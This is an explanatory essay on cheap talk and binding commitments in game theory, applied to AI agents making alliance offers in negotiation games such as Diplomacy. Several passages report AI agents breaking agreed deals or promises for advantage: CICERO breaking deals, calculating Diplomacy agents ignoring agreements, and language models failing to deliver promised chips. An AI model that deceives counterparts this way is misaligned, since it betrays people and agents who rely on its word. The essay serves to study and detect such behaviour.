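# Cheap talk and binding commitment: how far unenforced alliance offers show cooperation

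## What cheap talk and binding commitment are

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, cheap talk means messages that bind nobody and that no third party can verify, and sending them does not itself make the sender worse off. A binding commitment is a promise backed by something the promiser cannot later remove. Economists have worked with the distinction since the 1980s, and AI researchers now apply it to software agents that negotiate with one another and with people.

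Suppose four players are fighting over a map, and Red and Blue share a border. Red privately proposes to Blue that neither attack the other for three turns. Blue agrees and moves most of its troops to the far side of its territory, where Green is massing. When Red's turn comes, it has troops on the border, Blue has almost none there, and the rules let Red attack any neighbour. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, built a conquest game for AI agents and people in which players can make such pacts but nothing enforces them.

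Red's message is an alliance offer, one kind of cooperative message (any message that offers or affirms peace, help or joint action). How much cooperation it shows depends on what Red would gain by attacking and what would happen to Red if it did.

### Why Red is tempted

Osborne (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, defines a game by its players, the actions available to each player, and each player's preferences over the combinations of actions. Payoffs are numbers that represent those preferences, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. They cover everything the player cares about, so if Red hates breaking its word, Red's payoffs already include that dislike.

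The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named for a story in which police question two suspects separately and each suspect does better by informing on the other. The table below shows Osborne's payoffs, with Red's first in each cell. "Cooperate" means keeping the peace and "defect" means attacking.

| | Blue cooperates | Blue defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Red cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Red defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

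If Blue keeps the peace, Red gets 2 for keeping it too and 3 for attacking. If Blue attacks, Red gets 0 for keeping the peace and 1 for attacking. Red does better by attacking in both cases, and since the table is symmetric, so does Blue. Both attack and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 2 if both had kept the peace.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The only equilibrium in this table is mutual attack. If one player switches from mutual attack to peace, its payoff drops from 1 to 0. Mutual peace is not an equilibrium because a player who switches to attack raises its payoff from 2 to 3. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does.

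Osborne's players choose at the same time, while Red and Blue take turns. Taking turns doesn't help Blue, because once Blue has pulled its troops back, Red is choosing between payoffs of 2 and 3.

If we treat the payoffs as amounts and let *p* be the chance that Blue keeps the peace, Red can expect 2*p* from peace and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from attacking. Attacking is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so nothing Blue says about its plans can change Red's best action. But each rise of 0.1 in *p* adds 0.2 to Red's expected payoff whether or not it attacks, so a Red that plans to attack has as much reason to promise peace as one that doesn't. Farrell and Rabin (1996) reach the same conclusion in *Cheap Talk* with different payoffs, in an example where two partners each promise to work hard and then have no reason to do so.

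Not every tense border is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Osborne also gives a variant for arms races in which each country gets 3 if neither arms and 1 if both do. If only one arms, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country with these payoffs prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, so a message that changes its expectations could change its choice. Red probably has the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs if it needs Blue's land to win, but it may well have the arms-race payoffs if its interests lie elsewhere. Blue usually can't tell which payoffs Red has.

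### The three conditions of cheap talk

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, already used the three-part definition of cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) still describes it in nearly the same terms for language model agents, which are AI systems that use a large language model to choose actions in an environment as well as to produce text.

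Cheap talk has no direct effect on payoffs, but people respond to it, and their responses do affect payoffs. Farrell and Rabin therefore call it a verbal confusion to read "cheap" as "without effect". Blue, for example, moved troops because it believed Red's message. When the two sides want much the same thing, cheap talk can even convey all the information there is. Each of the three conditions matters separately, and changing one at a time in the case of Red and Blue shows how.

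**Costless.** If Red had to give up two troops to make a peace offer, fewer of the offers would come from attackers, because a Red that plans to attack next turn needs those troops more than a Red that plans to sit still. Economists call an act a costly signal when it hurts insincere senders more than sincere ones in this way. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves, in a model where some players never cooperate, that free messages carry no information because every type of sender wants the other side to cooperate more. It also proves that messages carry some information if their cost differs even very slightly between types.

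If the message is free again but the game blocks attacks across the border for three turns once both players have accepted, the commitment is binding. Red can type the same words, but Blue no longer needs to judge Red's character before moving its troops.

Cheap talk is **unverifiable**. Suppose Red also says that it has only two armies near the border, but the map hides Red's territory from Blue, so Blue cannot check the claim. If a referee can confirm the count, Red may still say nothing, but it can no longer gain by lying.

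A promise about next turn is harder to check than a count of armies because the promised action hasn't happened yet. A third party can establish only that Red made the promise and later broke it, which helps Blue only if the third party then acts on it. Courts need such proof before they award damages. A game that runs on software usually keeps a full log, so a breach is easy to prove. But if nobody with power over the players reads the log during play, their promises still work as cheap talk.

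### What makes a commitment binding

A commitment is binding when something outside the promiser's later choice either removes the option to break it or makes breaking it unprofitable.

Removing the option can be defined formally. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, studied AI agents in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders simultaneously. In their definition, a contract between two players restricts each player *i* to a subset *R*<sub>i</sub> of their possible actions *A*<sub>i</sub>, and any action outside that subset is a violation. Their "peace" contract rules out moving a unit into a province the other player occupies, entering or holding a supply centre (a province that supports units) the other player owns, and helping any unit do either.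 These terms are more exact than "let's be friends", which two players can interpret differently without either of them lying.

In the table above, a peace contract removes the "defects" row and the "defects" column, leaving only the 2, 2 cell. Both must be removed because if the contract bound only Red, Blue could defect and get 3, leaving Red with 0.

Making a breach unprofitable takes a penalty larger than the gain from the breach. Attacking gains a player 1 in either column, so attacking is still better after a fine of 0.5 (2.5 versus 2), while any fine above 1 makes peace the better choice whatever the other side does. The penalty doesn't have to come from a court. Farrell and Rabin remark that a real prisoner might tell an accomplice "if you fink on me, I'll kill you". If the accomplice believes the threat, finking is no longer the better choice, so the game is no longer a Prisoner's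 Dilemma.

An agreement in a computer game is engine-enforced if the game's software carries it out, so that players either cannot break it or are automatically penalized if they do. In a material transfer, a player hands over something valuable in the game, such as troops, money or territory, rather than just promising it. In O'Neill and colleagues' game, for instance, a player can place troops on another player's territory.

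*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) puts a material transfer, an unenforced promise and a contract that the game engine enforces into versions of one game. Two AI agents cross a small board of coloured squares and hand in a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One agent starts with all the red chips and the other with all the blue, so on many boards at least one needs the other's help.

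In the standard version, the agents swap chips immediately and owe each other nothing afterward. In another version, they promise to give each other chips for some later moves, but a partner can decline when the time comes. The researchers can also add a contract that lists particular squares. When an agent steps on one of them, the software takes the chip from its partner, and a partner without the chip scores zero for the game.

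Without a contract, the agents failed to deliver on 32% of the promised moves, averaged over six language models from 2025. The rate ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the small Qwen-3-30B. The count includes agents that had run out of the right chips, so some of these failures were not refusals.

### Intentions, agreements and enforced agreements

People use "deal", "promise" and "commitment" loosely, and three different things hide under the words.

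A player can state an intention without anyone else agreeing to anything. The official rulebook, Wizards of the Coast's *Diplomacy Rules* (2008), includes an example. The Russian player tells the German player that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to stay. Expecting Prussia to be empty, Germany has ordered an army into it and a fleet into the province that the German army was leaving. Neither can move because the Russian army is still in Prussia. Russia lied about its own plan, but neither player had agreed to any terms.

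An agreement needs acceptance from both sides. In one of the procedures that Kramár and colleagues gave their agents, a peace exists between two agents only if each has proposed it to the other, so a one-sided proposal restricts neither of them.

An enforced agreement needs both acceptance and something that holds the parties to it. The same researchers separated the two by experiment. They first made every agreement binding, then added agents that reached agreements by the same procedure but could ignore them when choosing moves. The more calculating of these agents assumed that their partners would keep the peace, picked the best reply to that, and won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

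Familiar arrangements differ mostly in what follows a breach:

| Arrangement | Have both sides accepted terms? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message in Diplomacy | Sometimes | Nothing under the rules; other players may retaliate |
| Handshake | Yes | A damaged reputation, perhaps no further business |
| Treaty | Yes, in writing | Protests, sanctions or retaliation; seldom a court that can compel a state |
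| Signed contract | Yes, in writing | Court-ordered payment, if the injured party sues and proves its case |
| Trade executed by game software | Yes | No breach is possible, because both halves happen together |

Whether an agreement is written or signed is a poor guide to whether it is cheap talk or a binding commitment. Diplomacy players may put their agreements in writing, but Wizards of the Coast tells them that these "do not bind a player". A signed contract also isn't binding in the sense used here if a party would gain more by breaking it than it would owe in damages.

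The table also doesn't show how often people keep each kind of promise. Two traders who meet every week may honour a handshake more faithfully than two strangers honour a contract that neither can afford to enforce in court. Haiku 4.5 paid for 99% of the moves it had promised to cover, although nothing forced it to pay. Evidence of how reliably a player keeps its promises therefore has to come from the player's behaviour, not from whether the rules enforce them.

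### Why this matters for reading transcripts

An AI agent's wording alone can badly mislead a reader about whether the agent is cooperative. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes descriptions of a counterparty that has only sent a message and of one that has signed a contract with penalties. One version of the message is an official communication "confirming their commitment", while one version of the contract refers to integrity and trust but not to any penalty, so a reader who sorted the two by tone could easily mix them up.

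Counting agreements is a better way to measure cooperation than counting friendly words, but it doesn't show whether the parties do what they agreed. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, human annotators labelled the messages that people and AI agents exchanged before playing. Both often said they meant to cooperate, and they often reached an agreement, but the human participants typically broke their promises once play began. In O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game, the AI agents closed a deal in 94% of their negotiations and kept about 70% of what they had agreed.

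Meta's researchers described CICERO, their 2022 Diplomacy-playing system, as "largely honest and helpful". *AI Deception* (2023) examined the game transcripts and found that CICERO had broken deals it had agreed to. Finding this required comparing the messages with the moves, because a promise the sender will break reads the same as one the sender will keep.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit an agent for keeping a pact it could not break. If the software blocks attacks on allies, we can't infer from an agent's record of kept pacts what it would do on Red's border. An unpaid promise is not always a betrayal either, since some agents in Wyse and colleagues' game failed to pay because they had run out of chips. To judge a friendly message, a reader needs to know whether the other side accepted, what the rules would have done about a breach, and whether the agent was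 able to keep its promise.

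## When a costless message is worth believing

If the rules do nothing about a broken promise, Blue's main reason to believe Red is that Red's own interests favour telling the truth. Game theorists have worked out fairly precisely when they do. Their results show that cheap talk can be more credible than its name suggests, but every game with cheap talk that has any equilibrium has one in which all players ignore the messages.

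### Ignoring every message is always an equilibrium

Suppose Blue guards its border equally heavily whatever Red writes. Red then gains nothing by varying its messages, so it may as well send the same friendly note every turn, whether or not it plans to attack. Blue can't infer Red's plans from that note, so it loses nothing by ignoring it. Neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy, a situation economists call a babbling equilibrium. Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games* that this equilibrium exists even when the two sides want exactly the same thing.

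Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant, Sally, and a firm, Rayco, which has one demanding job and one undemanding job. Only Sally knows her ability. If both want her in the job that fits it, she has no reason to lie, and in one equilibrium she states her ability and Rayco acts on it. In another, Rayco ignores what she says and gives her the undemanding job. Because nothing in the mathematics ties words to their dictionary meanings, there is also an equilibrium in which she says "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, as long as Rayco knows the code.

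Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium absurd in this case. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They understand a clear message even if they disbelieve it. This is an assumption about how people use language, and it doesn't follow from the payoffs. If we accept it, we learn little about alliance offers in particular from babbling equilibria, which also exist in games where talk plainly works, so the case against believing Red has to rest on Red's incentives.

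Talk also doesn't always reveal as much as the incentives allow. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and she earns most if Rayco hires her as a manager before it finds out which. In one equilibrium she reveals the answer anyway, but only because Rayco takes everything she says, including "I won't tell you", as naming one of the tasks. In practice, Sally would keep the answer to herself, and Rayco would understand that she was withholding it.

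### Two tests for a stated intention

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for statements about what the speaker will do next. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true. The first test concerns Red's incentives after it has sent the message, while the second concerns which kinds of Red would want to send it.

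Suppose Red and Blue have no conflict of interest. Green has a fort on the left and a fort on the right, and Red and Blue can capture either one only by attacking it together. Each gets 3 if they choose the same fort and 0 if they don't. Red writes, "I will go left." If Blue believes this and goes left, Red gets 3 from going left and 0 from going right, so the message is self-committing. If Red planned to go right, convincing Blue would leave Red with 0, so the message is also self-signalling, and Blue should believe it. Farrell and Rabin, who use the example of two colleagues choosing a restaurant, remark that people who insist the words might mean nothing tend to fail to coordinate.

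A small conflict of interest causes trouble even when each message passes both tests. Suppose the left fort is worth 2 to Red and 1 to Blue, and the right fort the reverse. If Red announces left and Blue simultaneously announces right, both are sincere, but they still haven't agreed on a fort. Farrell showed that in games like this, cheap talk achieves some coordination but never complete coordination.

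In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Red's message "I will cooperate" fails both tests. It isn't self-committing, because Red gets a higher payoff by attacking even if Blue believes the message, and it isn't self-signalling, because Red would want Blue to believe it even when planning to attack. Blue would also get a higher payoff by attacking, even if it believed Red.

But real players may not have these payoffs. Farrell and Rabin cite evidence that people playing for moderate stakes behave as if they would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. For them the game isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if the monetary payoffs are those of one, and a promise to cooperate can be self-committing.

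### Aumann's stag hunt

The hard case, the stag hunt, lies between pure coordination and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can catch rabbits alone. The game theorist Robert Aumann used this game in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) to argue that even an agreement both sides would want to keep can convey no information. Farrell and Rabin name the hunters Artemis and Calliope. Artemis's payoff comes first in each cell.

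| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Before they set out, Artemis tells Calliope, "I will hunt stag." The argument then goes like this:

1. If Calliope hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 from stag and 8 from rabbits, so she prefers stag.
2. If Calliope hunts rabbits, Artemis gets 0 from stag and 7 from rabbits, so she prefers rabbits. Both hunting stag and both hunting rabbits are therefore equilibria.
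3. If Calliope believes the promise, she hunts stag, and Artemis then wants to hunt stag too. The promise is self-committing.
4. Now consider an Artemis who has already decided on rabbits. She gets 8 if Calliope goes after the stag and 7 if Calliope competes with her for rabbits. She gains 1 if Calliope believes the promise, so it is not self-signalling.
5. An Artemis who means to hunt stag and an Artemis who means to hunt rabbits both want to make the promise. Calliope learns only that Artemis would like her to hunt stag, which she could already see from the table.

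Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, sum up the listener's reaction as "He would say that anyway". Calliope has reason to be careful, because she gets nothing if she hunts stag alone. If *p* is the chance that Artemis hunts stag, Calliope expects 9*p* from stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*, from rabbits. Stag is the better choice only if *p* is above 7/8.

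Joseph Farrell had answered the argument in 1988, before Aumann's chapter appeared in print. Clark and colleagues report that he found it compelling for a player who chooses her move before her message, but thought matters much less clear if she chooses her move after speaking. The order matters because, once Artemis has made the promise and is sure that Calliope believed it, she gets 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it.

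Artemis has reason to make the false promise only if she doubts that it will persuade Calliope to hunt stag. If she thinks Calliope is equally likely to hunt stag or rabbits, she expects 4.5 from hunting stag and 7.5 from hunting rabbits. She therefore hunts rabbits, but she still hopes Calliope believed her, because her payoff is 1 higher if Calliope hunts stag. She lies out of caution rather than greed, and would keep her promise if she were confident enough that Calliope trusted her. Farrell and Rabin see the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that cheap talk "will do a good deal" to bring the hunters to the stag.

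A promise to cooperate is even more credible in a model where players think only a few steps ahead. In Crawford (2017), *Modeling Strategic Communication*, the simplest strategic senders expect the listener to choose at random, so they announce rabbits and hunt rabbits. Senders who think a step further expect the listener to believe them, so they announce stag and hunt stag. Nobody in this model promises stag and then hunts rabbits, so Calliope can rely on the promise completely.

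The results of Clark and colleagues' experiment fall between these positions, closer to Aumann's. In a game with the same structure, when both players had announced the cooperative choice, both made it only 25% of the time. They did so 93% of the time in a very similar game where the safe choice paid the same whatever the other player did, so that a player planning it gained nothing by misleading anyone. In the first game, where Aumann's argument applies, talk still raised joint cooperation from 5.5% of rounds to 18.5%. A promise that is self-committing but not self-signalling therefore seems to be some evidence of cooperation, though much weaker evidence than its wording suggests.

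### Claims about strength and goals

Red may also make claims about facts only it knows, such as how strong it is or whose land it wants. Blue's belief cannot change these facts, so the self-committing test doesn't apply. Blue only has to ask whether Red would want Blue to believe the claim even if it were false.

Cheap talk can convey a private fact only if senders with different facts want different responses, as Sobel explains. "My army is too strong for you to attack" fails this condition because a weak Red wants to deter Blue at least as much as a strong one does. "I only want land in the south" also fails if a Red that wants Blue's land would like Blue to relax too.

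Claims about strength that carried no information as cheap talk become informative if Red can prove them. Suppose Red can show Blue its armies and cannot fake them. The strongest kind of Red shows them, because otherwise Blue might take it for an average one. The next strongest then has the same reason to show its armies, and so on, until Blue can treat a refusal as a sign of weakness. Blue therefore learns exactly how strong Red is, even though Red has no obligation to disclose it.

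Allies usually agree in part. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows a number and a listener who acts on the sender's report, where the two prefer different actions. They proved that in equilibrium the sender in effect divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected mistakes in the proof, and the theorem still stands.

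A lecturer at MIT OpenCourseWare works through the simplest case, in which the number only the sender knows is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. On the map, suppose Red's scouts can see how dangerous Green is, and Blue must decide what share of its army to send against Green. The number is then *t*, the share that would suit Blue best. Red wants Blue to send somewhat more, *t* + *b*, because this draws troops away from Red's border. Red doesn't want Blue to send everything, since Blue would then collapse elsewhere and leave Red to face Green alone. Each player's loss is the square of the difference between the share Blue sends and the share that player wanted. Blue knows the bias *b* but not *t*.

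Red cannot credibly report exact numbers. With a bias of 0.1, if Blue took reports at face value, Red would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. If Blue subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, Red would add another 0.1. Red can still convey something, as Farrell and Rabin explain, because a message does not have to have a precise meaning.

So let Red report just "low" or "high", with the cut between them at *c*. When Blue hears "low", it knows that *t* lies between 0 and *c*, and its best reply is the midpoint, *c*/2. When it hears "high", its best reply is (1 + *c*)/2. A Red whose *t* is exactly at the cut must like the two replies equally, so the share it wants has to lie halfway between them:

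*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*.

At a bias of 0.1 the cut is at 0.3, and Blue sends 0.15 of its army if Red reports "low" and 0.65 if Red reports "high". If Red knows that *t* is 0.25, it wants Blue to send 0.35. Reporting "low" gets Red 0.20 less than it wants, and reporting "high" gets it 0.30 more. Red would like to exaggerate slightly, but the only exaggeration available is too large, so it truthfully reports "low".

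Adding a "medium" message doesn't work at this bias. The halfway condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.4 here. Three intervals would need lengths greater than 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the whole range. So Blue can tell apart at most two messages. At a bias of 0.25, the cut falls to 0, the "low" interval disappears, and Red can convey nothing. In general, *k* distinct messages require a bias below 1/[2*k*(*k* − 1)].

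The table applies this rule to several biases. Its last column gives the reduction in Blue's average squared error compared with hearing nothing.

| Bias | Most messages Blue can tell apart | Cuts | Reduction in Blue's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

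Vague messages can be very useful. At a bias of 0.1, Red's choice between two words removes almost two thirds of Blue's error. At 0.2, Red still has two words, but they remove less than half as much error because Red now says "high" nine times out of ten.

The vagueness hurts Red as well. Crawford notes that both sides would do better on average if the sender could commit to telling the truth. With a bias of 0.1, that commitment would cut Red's average loss from about 0.041 to 0.010. Red gains nothing on average from its temptation to exaggerate, because Blue allows for it.

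### Alliance offers when only one player can win

Only one player can win the game, so Red and Blue cannot both get what they want, but Green may threaten them both before it ends. The figures below are invented percentage chances that Red wins from three different positions. Blue's chances mirror Red's, and Green has the rest.

| | Both keep the peace | Only Red attacks | Only Blue attacks | Both attack |
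|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Green is strong** | 35 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| **Green is weak** | 45 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| **Green is eliminated** | 50 | 70 | 30 | 50 |

While Green is strong, a war between Red and Blue mostly helps Green. If Blue keeps the peace, Red has a 35% chance of winning by doing the same and 30% by attacking, so "I won't attack you" is self-committing. It isn't self-signalling, because a Red that plans to attack also wants to be believed, since its chance is 30% against a trusting Blue and only 20% against a hostile one. This is a stag hunt, but it requires less trust than Aumann's. Each player prefers peace if it is more than two thirds sure the other will keep it, whereas Aumann's hunters have to be seven eighths sure.

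Once Green is weak, attacking improves Red's chances whatever Blue does. Red and Blue would both still prefer mutual peace to mutual war, by 45% to 40%, but they are now in a Prisoner's Dilemma and the same sentence fails both tests. After Green is eliminated, they lose even that shared interest, because any gain in Red's chances is an equal loss in Blue's. Crawford explains why talk is then uninformative in equilibrium. If Blue could learn anything useful from Red's message, Blue would use it to improve its own chances and so reduce Red's, and Red would do better to send a message that carried no information.

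Reports about facts lose their value in much the same way. While Green is dangerous, Red may want Blue to send only slightly more troops than Blue would choose for itself. As the danger recedes, the gap between what Red wants and what Blue would choose grows. If this gap, called the bias, reaches 0.25 in the uniform example, Blue can learn nothing from Red's scouts.

Nobody announces when Green has become weak, and a Red that has privately decided to turn on Blue has every reason to keep using the words that worked before. Blue can still look at the map and ask whether Red would gain by attacking a Blue that trusted it. If Red would gain now but would not have gained when it made its last offer, Blue has less reason to believe the new offer, even if Red has kept every promise so far and repeats the old offer exactly.

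An offer's credibility also depends on its content. "I will attack Green's left fort" is often easier to believe than "I won't attack you", because if Red needs Blue's help at the fort, it loses by sending Blue to the wrong place. But if Red would benefit from Blue attacking Green alone and wearing itself out, the promise to attack isn't self-signalling either.

A message that should carry no information can still do damage. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies faked invasion preparations in the Thames Estuary to suggest a landing at Calais. The two sides' interests were almost completely opposed, so in equilibrium the Germans should have ignored the display, but it fooled them. Crawford's explanation is that people reason only a few steps about each other and can misjudge how many steps the other side has taken. A late alliance offer may likewise persuade Blue to lower its guard, even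 though the offer is not reliable evidence of what Red will do.

### The argument for weak evidence, premise by premise

These results support a four-premise argument for discounting unenforced alliance offers. The premises rest on more than one kind of fact.

1. Sending the offer costs Red nothing, and nothing outside Red's later choice holds Red to it. *This depends on the rules of the game.*
2. A Red that plans to attack does better if Blue believes the offer. *This depends on the payoffs.*
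3. A Red that plans to attack therefore makes the offer about as often as a Red that plans to keep the peace. *This depends on how players behave, and on the payoffs if those include a dislike of lying.*
4. Gaining Blue's trust gives an attacking Red no reason to change its plan. *This depends on the payoffs.*

If all four conditions hold, attackers send Blue the offer about as often as peaceful neighbours do, so Blue should hardly change its estimate of what Red will do.

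An attacker usually wants its victim's trust, because an unguarded border is easier to cross. It does not want that trust when Red and Blue must meet at the same fort, and it may not want it when betrayal would bring a worse punishment than open hostility. Farrell and Rabin make this second point about two firms that agree to restrict output. If cheating led to a bad enough price war, a firm that planned to cheat would be better off without the agreement.

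The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook. It holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the last stage of a game with one winner, but fails in the stag hunt and while Green is strong. In the latter two cases, Red may send an offer before deciding what to do, see that Blue trusts it, and keep the peace for that reason. The offer was poor evidence of Red's plan when Red sent it, but it helped produce the cooperation it described. Checking only whether Red was sincere when it wrote the message would miss this effect.

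The third premise is the weakest part of the argument. An attacker loses nothing by sending a friendly message, but some attackers may still not send one. Farrell and Rabin themselves observe that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. If half of all attackers stayed silent while nearly every peaceful player made an offer, an offer would be moderate evidence that Red is peaceful, and silence would be strong evidence that Red is an attacker. The share of attackers who stay silent depends on who is playing Red, so Blue cannot work it out from the map or the payoff table.

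## How much an alliance offer should change a prediction

How much Red's offer should change Blue's prediction depends on how often players who will keep the peace make such offers, compared with players who will attack. If the two rates are close, the offer is weak evidence, however sincere it sounds.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose Blue thinks, before Red writes, that there is a 70% chance of peace. Bayes' rule, named after the British clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the estimate Blue should hold after reading the message. The rule is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't. A 70% chance is odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, write the rule as a multiplication, which for Red's message becomes:

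odds of peace after the message = likelihood ratio × odds of peace before it

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a message comes from players who go on to cooperate than from players who go on to attack:

likelihood ratio = share of future partners who send it ÷ share of future attackers who send it

If future partners send the offer twice as often as future attackers, the ratio is 2. The odds of peace rise from 2.33 to 4.67, which is an 82% chance. If both send it equally often, the ratio is 1 and Blue's estimate should stay at 70%. A ratio below 1 should lower the estimate.

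The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) points out that people who start from different estimates can still agree on the ratio. A trusting Blue that starts at 90% and a wary Blue that starts at 40% should multiply their odds by the same number. On Kass and Raftery's rough verbal scale, a ratio between 1 and 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention", 3 to 20 is positive evidence and 20 to 150 is strong.

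Sounding sincere should barely change the prediction. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) pooled research on 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. They judged 61% of the true statements to be truthful, but also 53% of the lies. The likelihood ratio of "this sounds truthful" is therefore about 1.15, which would raise the prediction for Blue from 70% to 73%. A long correspondence may be more informative. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) found that in the game Diplomacy, sudden shifts in the balance of politeness and positive sentiment between allies tended to precede a betrayal.

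### An offer that almost everyone makes

In O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game, 94% of the AI agents' negotiations ended in a deal. Suppose that 100 players negotiate, that 94 of them strike a deal, and that 30 of the 100 will later attack. (The 30 is an assumption, chosen for illustration.)

A deal is the strongest evidence of peace if the six players without one are all attackers. In that case, 24 of the 30 attackers (80%) and all 70 peaceful players struck a deal, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. Of the 94 players with a deal, 70 keep the peace, so Blue's estimate rises from 70% to about 74.5%. If the six players without a deal are all peaceful instead, the ratio is 0.91 and the estimate falls to 68%. A deal cannot move Blue's estimate outside this range, which Blue can work out without reading any messages.

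The upper limit is this low because deals are so common and attackers fairly common too. If only 10 of the 100 players were attackers, as few as four of them might have made a deal, and the ratio could be as high as 2.5. Human players in the same game reached a deal in only 73.5% of their negotiations. At that rate, with 30 attackers in 100, the ratio could be as high as 8.6 and the chance of peace after a deal as high as 95%. These are upper limits, and the true ratio could still be 1 if attackers and partners made deals equally often.

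A refusal can be far more informative than an acceptance. Blue's estimates after a deal and after a refusal, weighted by how often each happens, must average out to the estimate it started with:

70% = 0.94 × (chance of peace after a deal) + 0.06 × (chance of peace after a refusal)

If five of the six refusers are attackers, a deal raises the chance of peace to 73.4%, while a refusal lowers it to 17%. The refusal moves the estimate almost 16 times as far as the deal does. But if attackers refuse no more often than anyone else, neither a deal nor a refusal should change Blue's estimate. Blue should also check which side ended the talks, since a negotiation can fail because of Blue's own demands.

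Repeating the offer doesn't add much evidence, because a Red that was willing to send a false note on Monday will probably send another on Tuesday. Five friendly notes from Red are therefore not independent, and together they count for less than five independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 1.25 each, which would multiply to just over 3.

### Promises in a real set of games

People's promises can be nearly as uninformative as the deals in this example. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed games between 42 university students and AI agents with different personalities. The two players could talk before each round, then each chose to cooperate or defect. They got 2 points each if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 points and the cooperator got nothing.

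In 646 of the 1,008 rounds in the main analysis, the student announced a choice. About 96% of these announcements were promises to cooperate, and the students kept 72% of those promises. The promises were weak evidence of cooperation, because the students cooperated in about 70% of the 646 rounds overall. The published counts imply that a promise came before about 99% of their cooperative choices and 89% of their defections, so a promise was only about 1.1 times as likely before cooperation as before defection. Announcements of defection were rare but much more informative, since they were roughly 10 times as likely before defection as before cooperation.

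The ratio also depends on what the promise is compared with. In the other 362 rounds, students said nothing about their choice and defected more often. Across all 1,008 rounds, they promised cooperation before about 69% of their cooperative choices and 48% of their defections. That gives a ratio of about 1.45, so a promise raises the chance of cooperation from 64% to 72%. Some students who meant to defect apparently chose to say nothing rather than lie, which is part of why a promise was evidence of cooperation.

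A follow-through rate can't replace this calculation. O'Neill and colleagues' agents did about 70% of what they agreed to do. If they would have done the same things 70% of the time without an agreement, the agreements would be no evidence of how they would act.

Zhang and colleagues also asked eight language models to predict the students' choices, and the models relied too heavily on the promises. This was clearest in 53 rounds where a student announced a choice they had not yet made in that game. The models gave that choice a 13% chance without the conversation and 69% after reading it. The students actually made the announced choice 40% of the time, so the announcements justified raising the prediction, but by much less than the models did.

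### Measuring messages in bits

A likelihood ratio describes one message. To describe how informative a sender's messages are on average, researchers use mutual information, which they measure in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If Red will cooperate with probability *p*, the uncertainty about its action is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Before Blue reads Red's message, its uncertainty about Red's action is 1 bit if *p* is 50%, 0.88 bits if *p* is 70%, and 0 if the action is certain. The mutual information between Red's message and Red's action is that uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after Blue reads the message.

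In the best case of the 94% example, Blue starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about Red's action. A deal leaves 0.82 bits and a refusal leaves none, so the average afterward is 0.77. Learning whether Red struck a deal therefore reduces Blue's uncertainty by at most 0.11 bits on average. By comparison, if Red were equally likely to cooperate or defect, a message that correctly named its action 89% of the time would carry 0.5 bits, and one that was right 58% of the time would carry 0.02.

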